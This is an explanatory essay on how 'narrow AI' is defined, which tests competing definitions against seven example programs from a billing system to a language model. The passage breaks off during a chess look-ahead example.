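# What counts as "narrow AI": automated decision software, statistical models and narrow optimisers

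## The question and seven programs to test it on

Narrow AI is artificial intelligence that works only within a limited domain. People usually contrast it with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can learn and perform a wide range of tasks at about human level or above. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science written with guidance from over 100 experts, defines a narrow system as one built for a single task or a few very similar ones, such as ranking search results, classifying species of animals or playing chess.

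People also use the term much more loosely. TechnologyAdvice's *What is artificial intelligence (AI) software?*, a guide for business buyers, applies it to software that automates office processes, and adds that this sort of narrow AI "doesn't need to learn or improve". By this definition, almost any program that does one job by itself would qualify. Grace (2020), in *Automated intelligence is not AI*, objects to equating AI with whatever technology takes over human mental work. People once made toast by holding bread near a fire and watching it brown. A toaster removes the need to watch and judge by holding the bread at the right distance from a steady heat for the right time, and nothing in that process looks like thought.

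Suppose a bank's program rejects a loan application that no employee ever sees, or a telephone company's program calculates a bill and sends it. Is either program narrow AI?

People may answer no for two different reasons. They may think the program is ordinary software and not AI at all, which concerns the lower limit of the term. Or they may accept that it is AI but think it too versatile to count as narrow, which concerns the upper limit. Only the lower limit is in doubt for the billing program, which is clearly narrow because it issues telephone bills and does nothing else.

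*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper on levels of AGI, treats the two limits separately. It sorts systems on a grid, with rows for performance and columns for generality, and the bottom row holds things that are not AI. Calculators and compilers (programs that translate code into a form a machine can run) are there under "Narrow Non-AI", so a program can be narrow without being AI. The grid is less useful for finding the lower limit. The higher rows rank systems against human skill, yet a calculator beats everybody at arithmetic and is still in the bottom row. Something other than performance must keep it there, and the grid provides no test for it.

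Writers on AI safety usually care more about a third question, whether the program optimises anything, than about either limit. An optimiser is, roughly, a system that searches among possibilities for ones that score high on some measure, though writers disagree about the exact definition. In Gizmodo's *How Much Longer Before Our First AI Catastrophe?*, the journalist George Dvorsky warns that a powerful narrow AI could act on a badly stated goal and do great damage before anyone noticed. This is a worry about optimisers, and it fits some of his examples of software going wrong much better than others. Those examples include the Morris worm of 1988, which copied itself from machine to machine using tricks its author had written into it, and the trading algorithms involved in the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010.

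The upper limit also has practical consequences. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which came out of a meeting of more than 100 participants, covers general-purpose AI and excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars. Classifying a system as narrow therefore puts it outside that research agenda.

### The seven programs

The seven programs below are simplified versions of common types. They differ in who or what set their rules, how wide a range of tasks they handle, and whether they compare alternatives before producing an answer.

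**A telephone company's billing program** takes the customer's call records and the company's tariff, multiplies minutes by the rate, adds the line rental and prints a bill. For example, 200 minutes at 5p plus £12 rental comes to £22. Each step is a hand-written rule, an instruction that a person wrote in full, such as "if the call began after 7pm, charge the evening rate". When the tariff changes, a person changes the rule or the figures it uses.

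**A credit scorecard.** Facts about a loan applicant go in, such as income, years at the present address and missed payments. The program multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a cut-off, and out comes an acceptance or a refusal. The arithmetic is hardly harder than the telephone bill's, but nobody wrote the weights. A statistician chose the form of the formula and a computer estimated the numbers in it from the records of past borrowers. This is a fitted statistical model. A common form is logistic regression:

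p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ

Here p is the estimated probability that the applicant will default, the x's are the facts on the application, and the b's are the weights. Fitting the model means finding the b's that make the defaults and repayments in the records most probable.

An applicant could not tell such a scorecard from a program whose points a person had made up. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Support Compliance with the General Data Protection Regulation* (Kingston, 2017) describes a program of that kind, a 1991 mortgage assessor called X-MATE. Each of its hand-written rules identified a combination of facts and graded the risk it posed, and the program added the risks into one score. On 50 cases from a building society's bad debts department, it caught 95% of the defaulters without flagging anyone wrongly. The test was small, and the threshold seems to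 have been set on the same 50 cases, which would inflate the result. Still, X-MATE did a scorecard's job without any fitting, and Kingston classes it as AI.

**An airline scheduler that solves a linear program.** The airline's routes, its aircraft types, the running costs and the expected demand go in, and out comes a plan of how many hours a week each type should fly on each route. Write xᵢⱼ for the weekly hours that type i flies on route j, and cᵢⱼ for the cost of each such hour. The program must then

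minimise Σ cᵢⱼxᵢⱼ

while giving every route enough seats and flying no aircraft type for more hours than the airline has available. The sum to be minimised is the objective function, a rule that gives each possible plan a score (here a cost, so lower is better). The problem is linear because the objective and all the limits are plain sums of multiples of the x's. One standard method starts from a plan at a corner of the region that the limits allow, moves to a neighbouring corner if that is cheaper, and stops when no neighbour is. For linear problems, a corner with no cheaper neighbour is also the cheapest plan overall. People wrote the objective, the limits and the method. Nobody wrote the plan.

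**A chess program that looks ahead.** The program takes a position and returns a move. It generates its own legal moves, the opponent's replies, the replies to those, and so on to a set depth. It scores the final positions with a formula (a pawn might count 1 and a rook 5, with adjustments for the safety of the king), then works backwards to choose a move, assuming each side picks its best move. Generating and comparing possibilities in this way is called search. With about 30 legal moves in each position, looking four moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, produces about 30⁴, or 810,000, final positions.

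In the version meant here, a programmer wrote the scoring formula, so the program has learned nothing from data. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is a famous program of this general type. One article in Communications of the ACM classes it among "rule-based systems" but also stresses the thousands of next moves it evaluated, so "rule-based" and "searching" can describe the same machine. Another article in the same magazine notes that Deep Blue could only play chess and could not even move the pieces on a physical board. A program's domain is the range of inputs and tasks it can handle, and Deep Blue's was limited to chess positions and the choice of a move.

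**A spam filter trained on labelled mail** takes in an email and outputs a label, "spam" or "not spam". Its developers collect thousands of messages that people have already labelled, and a learning algorithm adjusts a weight for each word until the filter's labels match the human ones as closely as it can get them. This is machine learning, in which a method constructs the program's input-output mapping from data instead of a person writing it. The filter may well use the same logistic formula as the scorecard, but a scorecard might have a dozen weights that a statistician has reviewed one by one, while a filter might have tens of thousands that nobody has reviewed that way. The dispute about the lower limit is partly about whether this makes them different kinds of thing.

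The filter also shows the difference between training and use. During training, an algorithm tries changes to the filter's weights and keeps those that reduce errors, so there is an objective and something like a search. In use, the weights stay fixed and the filter makes one calculation for each email. Bengio and colleagues call this stage inference (the EU's AI Act gives that word a different, legal sense). An optimising process can therefore produce a program that only calculates when it is used.

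A **social media feed recommender** takes a user's past behaviour and a pool of recent posts and returns an ordered list of posts. A trained model estimates how likely the user is to click on, comment on or share each post. A formula combines these estimates into a score, perhaps counting a share as worth ten clicks, and the program sorts the posts by score. The predictions come from data, but people at the company chose what to predict and how much each reaction should count. Clicks are a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something the company cannot measure directly, such as whether the user is glad to have seen the post.

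**A general language model** takes in text and produces text. The model calculates a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, a procedure picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of writing and then refine it, partly by rewarding outputs that people prefer. The output may be a translation, working code or a summary of a contract. A user can also paste in an email and ask whether it is spam, or describe a loan applicant and ask for a decision, and the model will produce an answer. So a user can't tell from the task alone which kind of program is doing it.

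### Where people agree and where they argue

The chess program is the easiest to classify. Bengio and colleagues use chess as an example of narrow AI, and so does *Narrow AI*, a short entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where much writing about AI safety appears. Morris and colleagues place Deep Blue near the top of their narrow column. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay arguing against building AGI, also lists chess-playing programs, although it defines narrow AI as AI "trained for a specific task or family of tasks". Many current chess programs have a trained component, but the look-ahead program described above has none. People still call it narrow AI, which suggests that they are more certain that chess programs are narrow AI than they are about the definition.

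Spam filters and recommenders are almost as clear-cut. *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) for the oil and gas industry* (2024), a review article, names both as applications of narrow AI. The public is less sure. Pew Research Center (2023) gave American adults a multiple-choice quiz on everyday uses of AI, and 51% identified the sorting of email as spam, against 57% for music playlist recommendations and 65% for customer service chatbots. The quiz was given to 11,004 people in December 2022, according to Pew Research Center's *Test your awareness of artificial intelligence in everyday life*. Pew chose the correct answers beforehand, so the figures measure how far the public shares its classification, not whether that classification is correct. When Pew later asked an open question for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 29% said chatbots were the first technology that came to mind as AI, and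 3% said search engines. Many people's typical example of AI is therefore now the chatbot, which may not be narrow.

At the lower limit of narrow AI, people disagree about the billing program, the scorecard and the scheduler. Journal of Accountancy's *What is artificial intelligence* rejects the idea that software becomes AI by doing what people once did in their heads. A calculator does that but applies no intelligence, because a person supplies the numbers and picks the operation. A telephone bill is a string of such calculations. But Morris and colleagues count simple rule-based systems as the weakest grade of narrow AI, so on their view hand-written rules alone don't disqualify the billing program. Their example is SHRDLU, a program from around 1970 that followed typed English commands about a world of toy blocks. If SHRDLU counts as narrow AI and a calculator doesn't, a billing program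 with several hundred rules about tariffs and discounts lies somewhere between them.

The scorecard's weights come from data, but lenders used such formulas, and called them statistics, long before anyone sold them as AI. The scheduler can find a plan that no employee could work out by hand, but it learns nothing from doing so. Its method comes from operations research, a field with its own name and history.

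The language model is the disputed case at the upper limit of narrow AI. LessWrong treats generality as a matter of degree and considers language models fairly general, because text is a large domain, but less general than humans. Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT in their general column as "Emerging AGI", and in the same grid put the best language models in the narrow column for certain tasks, such as short essays and simple coding. Those placements date from September 2023, and the models have improved a great deal since, but they still show that a system can attempt a wide range of tasks and be good at only some of them. Bengio and colleagues class language models as general-purpose AI, which is neither narrow AI nor AGI. They keep the term AGI for a hypothetical system that at least equals people on all or almost all cognitive tasks.

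None of these disagreements matches the distinction that safety writers care about. The airline scheduler has the most explicit objective function of the seven programs, yet it is among those that people least readily call AI. People accept the spam filter as narrow AI with little argument, but when it runs, it calculates a number for each email and checks that number against a cut-off, without comparing alternative courses of action.

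## What the word "narrow" means

The terms "narrow AI", "weak AI" and "AI short of AGI" come from different debates, though people often use them interchangeably. The debate about weak AI had nothing to do with how many tasks a program can handle.

### Where the term came from

IBM's *Understanding the different types of artificial intelligence*, an explainer for general readers, gives "weak AI" as another name for narrow AI and "strong AI" as another name for AGI. The philosopher John Searle used the terms differently in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). He called "weak AI" the view that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, for instance by letting researchers state and test hypotheses more precisely. "Strong AI" was the view that a computer with the right program is a mind and literally understands things.

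Searle's strong and weak AI differ over whether a program can have a mind, not over how many tasks it can do. A chess program that understood chess as fully as a person does but could do nothing else would prove strong AI right, though it would be as narrow as Deep Blue. If a program did every office job without understanding any of them, it would be general but would give strong AI no support. "Narrow" and "strong" are therefore not opposites, and calling a spam filter "weak AI" brings in a question about minds that has no bearing on what the filter can do.

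Morris and colleagues credit Gubrud (1997) with the first use of the term "artificial general intelligence". In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud warned that self-copying molecular factories, or military production that AI had fully automated, could make a confrontation between evenly matched powers unstable. Morris and colleagues quote the paper's definition, under which an AGI would rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and be usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence. This definition sets a high standard for general systems but doesn't describe systems that fall short of it.

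The inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote about narrow AI in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), and *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) collects the passages. In one, narrow AI performs a specific and useful function that once required human intelligence, and does so "at human levels or better". In another, Kurzweil mentions only the functions, with no requirement about performance. He also expected narrow AI to become steadily less narrow as developers combined methods, until it was as flexible as people.

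It isn't clear who first used the term "narrow AI". IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* links it to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who popularised "AGI" in a 2007 book and contrasted it with what he "dubbed" narrow AI, but Kurzweil had used "narrow AI" in print two years earlier. Goertzel's *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) describes narrow AI as the historical antonym of AGI. He says a general system can cope with problems quite different from those its makers expected, while a narrow one usually needs a person to reprogram or reconfigure it when the context changes even a little.

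Kurzweil's definition contains something like a lower limit, since the function must once have needed human intelligence, but it excludes very little. Clerks used their intelligence to work out telephone bills, and the billing program does this faster and with fewer mistakes, so it meets even the stricter version. In a 2014 passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists calculators alongside chess programs as machines that outperform people in narrow domains. He was contrasting both with a machine that could replace people in all domains, and the difference between a calculator and a chess program doesn't matter for that purpose.

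The other writers also needed a name for whatever wasn't general yet, and had no reason to decide how simple a program could be and still qualify for it. If "narrow AI" has a lower limit, it has to come from the word "AI".

### Four things that can be narrow

A program can be narrow in the inputs it handles, the tasks it does well, the goals it pursues or the means it has of acting. In the table below, a goal is a score that the program uses, while running, to rank its possible outputs. This definition is rough, and a stricter one would have to specify what counts as an optimiser.

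| Program | Inputs | Tasks it does well | Goal while running | Means of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing program | Call records and a tariff | Working out telephone bills | None | Prints a bill |
| Credit scorecard | A few facts about an applicant | Estimating the risk of default | None | Accepts or refuses |
| Airline scheduler | Routes, aircraft, costs, demand | Finding the cheapest plan | Lowest total cost | Outputs a plan |
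| Chess program | Chess positions | Choosing chess moves | A high-scoring position | Returns a move |
| Spam filter | Any email | Telling spam from other mail | None | Attaches a label |
| Feed recommender | A user's past behaviour and a pool of posts | Predicting reactions to posts | A high predicted reaction score | Orders a list |
| Language model | Any text | Many, including translation, coding and summaries | No fixed one; the user's request usually supplies it | Writes text, and more if connected to other software |

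The billing program and the scorecard are narrow in inputs, tasks and means. They have no goal at all, which is different from having a narrow one. The spam filter accepts text in almost any style and on almost any subject, but it only classifies that text as spam or not, so a wide range of inputs doesn't make a program general.

A program with one very limited kind of action can still have large effects. The recommender can only put posts in order, but when millions of people read its lists, the order can shift a great deal of attention from one subject to another.

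Whether the scheduler is narrow depends on whether one counts the complete package or only the solver inside it. The complete package, with its forms for routes and aircraft types, is a narrow system. The solver handles any problem that people can write as a linear program, which covers a good part of industrial planning. Nothing in its method refers to aircraft, so given the prices of grain and soya and the nutrients a cow needs, it would find the cheapest cattle feed by the same steps.

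A system's goals can also be narrower than its abilities. A person who cares only about winning at chess may still be able to drive and cook, and some arguments about AI risk concern systems with one goal and many abilities.

Goertzel's remark about reprogramming suggests a practical test, which is to change a system's job slightly and see how much work people have to do. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, apply it to chess. If someone changed the rules, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people had reworked it. When spammers change their wording, people have to label new messages and retrain the spam filter, but they don't have to rewrite the program. The scheduler needs only a few more numbers to handle a new route, although somebody would have to add a new limit to the problem if a law on crew rest were passed. A user can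 change a language model's job by typing a different request.

The amount of work needed to adapt a system varies continuously, and ranking systems by it doesn't match the usual idea of what counts as AI. The scheduler adapts to a new route more easily than the chess program adapts to a new rule, yet people are much more willing to call the chess program AI.

### Breadth as a matter of degree

Legg and Hutter turn this kind of flexibility into a formula. They start from the idea that intelligence is an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that receives information and responds with actions, and its environment is whatever it deals with. At each turn, the environment supplies an observation and a reward, a number that shows how well the agent is doing, and the agent replies with an action.

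Their example is a game in which someone tosses two 50-cent coins and a player guesses how many heads will come up. A player who guesses right keeps both coins. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the dollar (or nothing) is the reward. The framework thus has a place for each kind of narrowness: observations are the agent's inputs, actions are its means, and the reward sets a goal. The formula measures how widely the agent does well:

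Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- π is the agent, described by the probability that it takes each possible action after any given history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ is one environment, described by the probability of each observation and reward after any given history.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
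- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, a number from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Every extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ(π) is the total, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

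The weights are necessary because the infinitely many environments in E can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data.

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits (real ones would be far more complex). Their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A specialist that earns the full reward in the most complex environment and nothing elsewhere scores 1/1,024, or about 0.001. A mediocre all-rounder that earns half the reward in each of the two simpler environments and nothing in the third scores ½ × (1/8 + 1/32), or about 0.078, which is 80 times the specialist's score.

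This is why Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue's universal intelligence is very low. It does extremely well at chess, but chess has a small weight because it is a fairly complex environment, and Deep Blue does badly nearly everywhere else. They rank it below a simple learning program that keeps a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed. Nine times out of ten, that program picks the action with the best record for the current observation, and otherwise it acts at random. It would lose every chess game against Deep Blue, but it can learn simple patterns in a huge number of other environments.

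An even simpler program, one that prints "1" forever, can score above zero. In the coin game it always guesses one head, which is the best possible strategy when the coins are fair, and it wins half the rounds. (The rewards would have to shrink from round to round to keep the total below 1.) Some environments also give the full reward whatever the agent does. The billing program would get some reward there too, once somebody had decided how to turn observations into call records and bills into actions.

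AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer could run, is at the other end of the scale, with the highest possible score. The formula gives no point between the two at which narrow AI begins or ends. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reach the same conclusion without the mathematics. They argue that even the simplest thing that uses information to pursue a goal succeeds in some environments, and that nothing finite succeeds in all of them. In a talk, Goertzel (2007) had likewise distinguished AGI research from research on both narrow AI and "totally general AI", which makes AGI itself only partly general.

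The formula has serious weaknesses as a measure of breadth. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Hutter acknowledge this and present the formula as a definition, leaving practical tests for later. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), a paper on rival ways of comparing agents, adds that simple environments dominate the result. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but the rest determine nearly the whole score.

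A more damaging objection, from Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), is that a suitable choice of reference computer can make an agent's score depend almost entirely on any single environment. If that environment is chess, Deep Blue becomes one of the most intelligent agents. Legg and Hutter reply that two reference computers' measures of an environment's complexity can differ by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of the program that lets one computer imitate the other, and that this number is small for reasonable computers. But an environment's weight depends exponentially on its complexity, so a difference of only 20 bits changes the weight by a factor of about a million.

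The formula supports the claim that breadth comes in degrees, but gives much less support to the idea that there is one correct scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that such a scale exists, because there are countless possible goals and environments, and any way of weighting them is somewhat arbitrary. Humans look narrow too if the list of tasks includes sensing electric fields in water or talking to dolphins by echolocation. Chilson and Schwitzgebel still accept that chess machines are narrower than humans by almost any plausible measure, and that seems right. People can often agree that one system is broader than another without agreeing on how to measure the breadth of either.

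### The two columns in the DeepMind grid

Morris and colleagues rate performance and generality separately instead of using a single number. Generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance. A "Competent" system must do at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one must reach the 90th percentile and an "Exceptional" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everybody. A general system's rating depends on the minimum it achieves over most tasks, so a few excellent results don't raise it.

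This makes breadth depend on the level of performance required, which is why the language models of 2023 have entries in both columns. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks belong on the list and what share of them a general system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but probably below 100%, since individual humans are uneven too. They do insist on the ability to learn new skills, arguing that developers can't prepare a system for every possible use.

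The "Narrow Non-AI" cell in "Levels of AGI", which includes the calculator, fits badly with the paper's principle of defining AGI by what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. Applied to narrow systems, that principle would make the calculator "Superhuman Narrow AI", since no person can match its arithmetic. The "General Non-AI" cell has the same problem. Its example is Amazon Mechanical Turk, a service through which people do small online jobs for pay, and it counts as non-AI because humans do the work. Both cells make sense only if the way a system works matters.

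The September 2025 version still has the non-AI row and the 2023 placings of language models, but it renames the fourth level from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional". *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a column called "Broad" between narrow and general, for systems that handle diverse and complex tasks in several domains. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) propose five levels of generality, the highest of which covers every human cognitive task in every domain. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object that the original grid makes generality a binary property.

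The complaint is fair, and more columns do help with systems that are neither specialists nor able to do everything. But they can't help at the lower limit, because SHRDLU, the blocks-world program that Morris and colleagues count as AI, would share the narrowest column with the calculator however many columns there were.

### Are language models narrow?

IBM's explainer on types of AI classes ChatGPT as narrow because "it's limited to the single task of text-based chat", while LessWrong describes language models as fairly general. Both can be right only if the two sources define "narrow" differently.

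IBM's reason describes how people communicate with ChatGPT. A translator, a programmer and a tax adviser may all work entirely by email, yet they do different tasks. In terms of the table above, IBM confuses a limit on the program's means of acting with a limit on what it does well. The page is also old, as it still names Bard, a chatbot that Google renamed Gemini in 2024.

ChatGPT also ends up in that category for a second reason. IBM's page divides AI by capability into narrow AI, AGI that can learn and perform any intellectual task a human can, and a "super AI" beyond that, and it says only narrow AI exists today. Under these definitions, a system that does a thousand kinds of intellectual work but not every kind must be classed as narrow. "Narrow" then means only "short of AGI", and it covers everything from a program that calculates telephone bills to one that writes telephone billing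 software.

LessWrong reaches a better conclusion, but the reason it gives is incomplete. It cites the size of the domain of text, but the spam filter also operates on text. The two programs differ in how many jobs each can do at a useful level and how much work it takes to move from one job to another. The filter has one job, while the language model needs only a new request to switch to a different one.

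That difference was already large in 2023, when two AI researchers, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, argued that the leading language models were already AGI. The models could discuss a wide range of topics, work in several languages, handle images as well as text, and pick up a new task from a few examples. Morris and colleagues replied that breadth isn't enough, since a system that can write code or do mathematics but isn't reliably correct shouldn't yet count as AGI. The two sides disagreed about whether the models were good enough to count as fully general, but neither thought the models did only one thing.

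Newer sources continue that dispute at the upper end. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems from 0% to 100% across separate abilities. It finds that GPT-4 and GPT-5 lack many of the core abilities. More capable models have followed since OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so these scores no longer describe the best systems. They showed that GPT-5 was less general than a well-educated adult, but not that it was narrow. A narrow system such as a spam filter could not attempt most of the tests.

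Chilson and Schwitzgebel (February 2026) expect AI systems to keep combining superhuman results with mistakes that few people would make. They argue that failing an apparently obvious task doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, and that a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that it has abilities beyond that kind of test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) finds that existing benchmarks still don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. It is partly because of these gaps that we don't know how general current models are, but whether they are narrow is much easier to answer. Bengio and colleagues class language models as "general-purpose AI", which describes the models in use in 2026 far better than IBM's description does.

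A company can still build a narrow product out of a language model. Suppose it puts the model behind a program that accepts only emails, asks the model whether each one is spam, and discards any reply except "spam" or "not spam". Morris and colleagues hold that a system's abilities, not how people deploy it, should decide whether it counts as AGI. By the same reasoning, the model inside this product is as general as before. The product as a whole does one job and has two possible outputs, like the filter trained on labelled mail.

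## Defining AI by the task a program performs

Behind the loosest uses of "narrow AI" is an idea that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky turned into a definition in 1968. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, quotes it: AI is the science of building machines that can do what would "require intelligence if done by humans". Kurzweil's account of narrow AI, with its functions that once required human intelligence, is a later version. For the bank's loan program, the argument goes like this:

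1. Deciding on a loan takes intelligence when a person does it.
2. The bank's program decides on loans.
3. Whatever does a task that takes intelligence in a person is itself intelligent.
4. So the bank's program is intelligent.

People seldom state line 3, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. The claim about people is plausible, since a loan officer has to read the application, weigh a steady job against two missed payments, and notice when the figures don't add up. Saying that the program decides on loans is also reasonable, at least if nobody reviews its refusals. The argument is weakest where it moves from a claim about the task to a claim about the machine.

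If performing a task that requires intelligence in people makes a program intelligent, then a pocket calculator is intelligent. To divide 4,371 by 47 on paper, a child has to estimate how many 47s go into 437, multiply, subtract, bring down a digit and estimate again. Most children need years of school before they can do this reliably, and the calculator gives 93 at once.

A printed multiplication table is an even simpler case. The reader does the looking up, so someone might say that the table itself does nothing. A programmer can automate that step by storing the 144 products from 1 × 1 to 12 × 12 and writing one instruction that returns the entry for any two of those numbers. A machine then performs the task, although the programmer has added only the looking up to the printed table.

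A defender of the argument can consistently accept these results and call the calculator a very weak AI, but the term then excludes as little as it did under Kurzweil's definition. The airline scheduler and the feed recommender qualify as easily as the billing program, because planners used to draw up airline schedules and editors used to choose what readers saw first. Most other useful software would also qualify.

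### Doing without the thought

The argument also fails for machines that aren't computers. Besides the toaster, Grace gives several household examples. A person cleans an oven by looking at the dirt, working out what it is and planning how to remove it, while a self-cleaning oven just gets very hot. Carving a rabbit out of chocolate takes knowledge of rabbits and knives, but a mould has all the necessary detail in its shape. Someone pouring orange juice must recognise the juice and the glass and watch both. An automatic dispenser has a button that a glass can press only from a few positions, and the juice runs into a spot that the glass covers in all of them.

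Grace's explanation is partly economic. People often use thought where some other resource would do, because they have thought to spare. You could make toast without watching it by leaving slices at many distances from the fire and eating the one that came out right, but this would waste a lot of bread. Flexible intelligence is useful for nearly everything, so people always have some available, whereas a device suited to one job has to be designed and built. The device becomes worth building if the same problem keeps coming up, as it does for a bank that receives thousands of similar applications.

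One reader objected in a comment that a toaster removes the need to watch the bread rather than automating that work. A machine that automated it would take in information about the bread and the fire, and decide when to turn the slice. This is a good distinction, and it makes the toaster a poor comparison for the bank's program, whose answer depends on the facts of each case. But a calculator's answer also depends on its inputs. The objection shows that the program automates a decision, but that is not enough to show that it is intelligent.

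Another commenter pointed out that somebody had to think hard to make the rabbit mould, which only saves people from repeating that effort. The commenter would find it much harder to deny that a machine was AI if it could produce a suitable mould on request without further help. Such a machine might be narrow AI if it merely searched online adverts for a mould, and something more general if it designed one from earlier examples. Grace agreed that this was close to what the essay had in mind. On this view, we should look for intelligence in whatever produced the device.

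### Skill and the acquisition of skill

Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns its built-in knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. He treats skill as a product of intelligence. If an engineer writes a chatbot by specifying an answer to each possible query, Chollet attributes the intelligence to the engineer and considers the finished program no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof.

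Developers can therefore give a program skill without making it intelligent. They can build in their own knowledge, as the billing program's developers did, or supply enormous amounts of data. Chollet imagines a table that stores situations and the right action for each, and responds to a new situation with the action for the most similar stored one. With enough entries, such a table could expertly play any video game for which developers can generate unlimited examples, but it would fail in any situation unlike those it had stored. So a program that learned from data isn't automatically intelligent either.

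Chollet grades programs by how far they can cope with what is new:

- A program that plays noughts and crosses by running through every possible game doesn't generalise at all, because nothing can surprise it.
- An image classifier that can label new pictures of cats and dogs generalises "locally", within one familiar kind of task.
- A robot that could make coffee in any kitchen would generalise broadly.
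- People generalise further still, to tasks that share only abstract features with anything they have met.

The billing program belongs in the same category as noughts and crosses, if its rules cover every possible call. The spam filter and the scorecard generalise locally. Chollet allows that a program can generalise without learning if it copes with cases its developers never saw, so X-MATE, the mortgage assessor with hand-written rules, also generalises locally. Whether a program is hand-written or learned therefore doesn't determine whether it can handle something new.

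*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts Chollet's efficient skill acquisition as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it captures the whole intuitive notion. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that his definition may be too narrow in practice, because his benchmark consists of abstract puzzles and could end up measuring a talent for that kind of puzzle. The definition is also hard to apply to a system that has stopped learning. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) proposes a related measure, the useful structure a system gains for each unit of work it dissipates, and points out that a deployed system with nothing left to learn scores zero. The paper interprets this score as showing that the system is currently acquiring nothing, not that it has no intelligence.

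These criticisms matter less for the loan argument than for a theory of intelligence. The loan argument depends only on Chollet's claim that a machine can be good at a task without having the abilities a person would need for it, and the calculator example establishes that. His definition of intelligence would make a poor lower limit for narrow AI, because it would exclude Deep Blue and nearly everything else people call narrow AI. Chollet himself doesn't use it that way, since he writes of "a chess-playing AI" while denying that such a program displays intelligence.

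### The AI effect

Someone who calls the loan program AI may suspect the doubters of changing the standard after a program meets it. The historian Pamela McCorduck described how critics responded to each new success, such as a program that played good checkers, by saying that it wasn't really thinking. This pattern is now known as the AI effect. The roboticist Rodney Brooks complained in 2002 that once people understand a system, they dismiss it as mere computation.

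What counts as AI was never very firmly fixed. Brooks (2018) recounts in *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"* that the 1955 proposal that introduced the term didn't define it, and that other researchers adopted it at once without asking for a definition. He also writes that almost all the early AI experiments depended on tree search, a method of exploring branching possibilities that came out of early game-playing programs. Tree search is now, he says, a basic tool across computer science, and few people who use it would say they were doing AI.

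Expert systems had a similar fate. They applied if-then rules, which developers had usually drawn from interviews with specialists, and in the 1980s they were the best-known commercial form of AI. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system called XCON to work out which components each customer's order needed. Enthusiasm collapsed towards the end of the decade, but companies still buy much the same technology as "business rules" software. In 1991, a bank that installed X-MATE, a late expert system, could say that it was using AI, though it might call the same rules its lending policy if it wrote them today.

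Denying that a loan program is AI may reflect the same bias. There is some reason to think so for XCON and X-MATE, whose rules didn't change when the fashion did. A person who accepted them as AI in 1985 and rejects them now should be able to say what they have since learned about the programs. The billing program is different. Companies were running payrolls and accounts on computers in the 1950s, and they called it data processing. The AI effect describes programs losing the label, so it can't explain why people withhold it from programs that never had it.

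When people did withdraw the label, they sometimes had a good reason. Chollet quotes a complaint that a person who beat the world chess champion would seem very bright, so it is unfair to think less of a machine that does it. He replies that we judge the person this way because we know that nobody is born knowing chess. Anyone who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, and could have used it to learn other things. This inference doesn't work for a machine that reached the same skill by another route. In the 1970s many researchers expected that a chess champion would need planning, learning and much of the rest of human reasoning. Deep Blue showed that they were wrong about chess, so it was reasonable for them to stop treating chess as a test of intelligence.

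If "AI" means intelligence in a machine, Chollet's reply is a good reason to refuse the label to both Deep Blue and the loan program. If it means the techniques that AI researchers developed, tree search and expert systems remain AI however ordinary they become, and dropping them from the list is a historical mistake. Neither meaning supports the loan argument, because neither defines AI by the task alone.

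### One game, two methods

The chess program shows how much a definition by task leaves out. Suppose the program has three possible moves, A, B and C, and the opponent has two possible replies to each. The program scores the six resulting positions in pawns, where +5 means the program is about a rook ahead.

| Program's move | Scores after the two replies | Score if the opponent replies well |
|---|---|---|
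| A | +5 or −4 | −4 |
| B | +1 or +2 | +1 |
| C | 0 or +3 | 0 |

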